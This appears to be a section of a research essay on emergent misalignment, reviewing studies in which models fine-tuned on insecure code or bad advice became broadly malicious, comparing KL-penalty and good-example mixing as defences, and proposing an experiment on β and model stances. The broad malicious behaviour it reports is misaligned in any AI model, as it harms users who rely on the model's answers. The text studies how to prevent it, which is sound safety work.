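The models that became malicious after training on insecure code are an extreme case of drift. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies that let customers fine-tune their models could prevent it. The team trained models on four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice) and penalized KL divergence from the original, well-behaved model.

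The penalty was quite effective at preventing broad misbehavior, and the models' answers stayed coherent. But it also kept the models from learning the narrow behavior in the data and interfered with harmless tasks. For example, models did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required behavior very different from the original model's. The penalty applies to all changes alike, so it restricts a customer with an unusual but legitimate task as much as one with harmful data.

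The protection is also fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues from the same year, in which misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain this by showing that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment. It takes a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution. If so, limiting training to small changes doesn't necessarily favor harmless ones.

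Mixing good examples into the training data worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model,

with a small constant added to the denominator. A high score marks an ordinary, helpful answer that misaligned models find much less likely. After the researchers filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent, the highest-scoring examples prevented most of the broad misbehavior and still let the models learn both the narrow behavior and the harmless tasks.

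This result matters more to the dispute about evidence than the penalty's success does. The insecure-code examples number in the thousands and are consistent, so a rule based only on their strength would let the model move far. But they contain no direct evidence about how the model should answer questions on medicine or family life. The added examples supply some of that evidence, whereas a KL penalty makes up for its absence by limiting the model's whole response to the training.

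### If the starting model is worse than the feedback

Staying close makes sense only if the starting model's stances are worth keeping, and they may not be. WildChat's neutrality came largely from refusals, and nobody chose it as a position on immigration. Released models have leanings too. On party questions outside the training set, the instruction-tuned versions of Liu and colleagues' three models leaned 13, 6 and 15 points away from an even split, while base models fine-tuned on balanced answers leaned 4, 2 and 9 points. If a representative group of annotators disagrees with the starting model, a strict penalty favors stances it picked up by accident from its data over the annotators' considered judgment.

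Returning to the base model doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues' base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content. This kind of test could detect no opinions in them, so it gives developers no original set of values to stay close to.

Defenders of a penalty for moving away from the starting model can reply that they value that model because it is known, even if it isn't good. Developers can test its stances before training, but they can't test then how a biased set of votes will change the model's stances on topics nobody voted on. The penalty delays improvement if the feedback is right, but limits the damage if the feedback is wrong in a way that nobody has noticed.

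This reply is reasonable if developers have examined the reference model, but it supports improving that model first at least as much as it supports a high β. In Liu and colleagues' work, a round of fine-tuning on balanced answers removed every initial preference. Developers could correct the reference model this way, test it, and only then penalize distance from it. The flipped answers suggest that corrected stances might be less stable than those learned from the start, so developers would have to repeat the tests after each later stage.

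### An experiment on β and stances

A good test would combine Liu and colleagues' mixtures with Bhatia and colleagues' free-text questions. Researchers could train on 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% majorities with several values of β, and vary the number of examples separately. They would also add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, because stances move most during that stage. For each run, they would record the model's stances on topics in the training data and on other topics, along with the KL distance on both sets of prompts.

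A penalty that only slows learning would reduce both the change on the topics in the data and the drift on other topics. To protect against value drift, it would have to leave less drift on other topics than a shorter run that reaches the same stances on the topics in the data. The researchers could then compare a fixed β with one that depends on the size of the majority and the number of examples. They should also compare both with a run that mixes in examples about the other topics, because a few hundred of those might reduce drift more than any value of β.

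Researchers would need to repeat the runs from reference models that lean in opposite directions. If the strength of the feedback determines how far a model moves, the two sets of runs should end with similar stances when feedback is strong. If they stay far apart even after a large and nearly unanimous set of votes, the penalty is mainly preserving the reference models' original stances.
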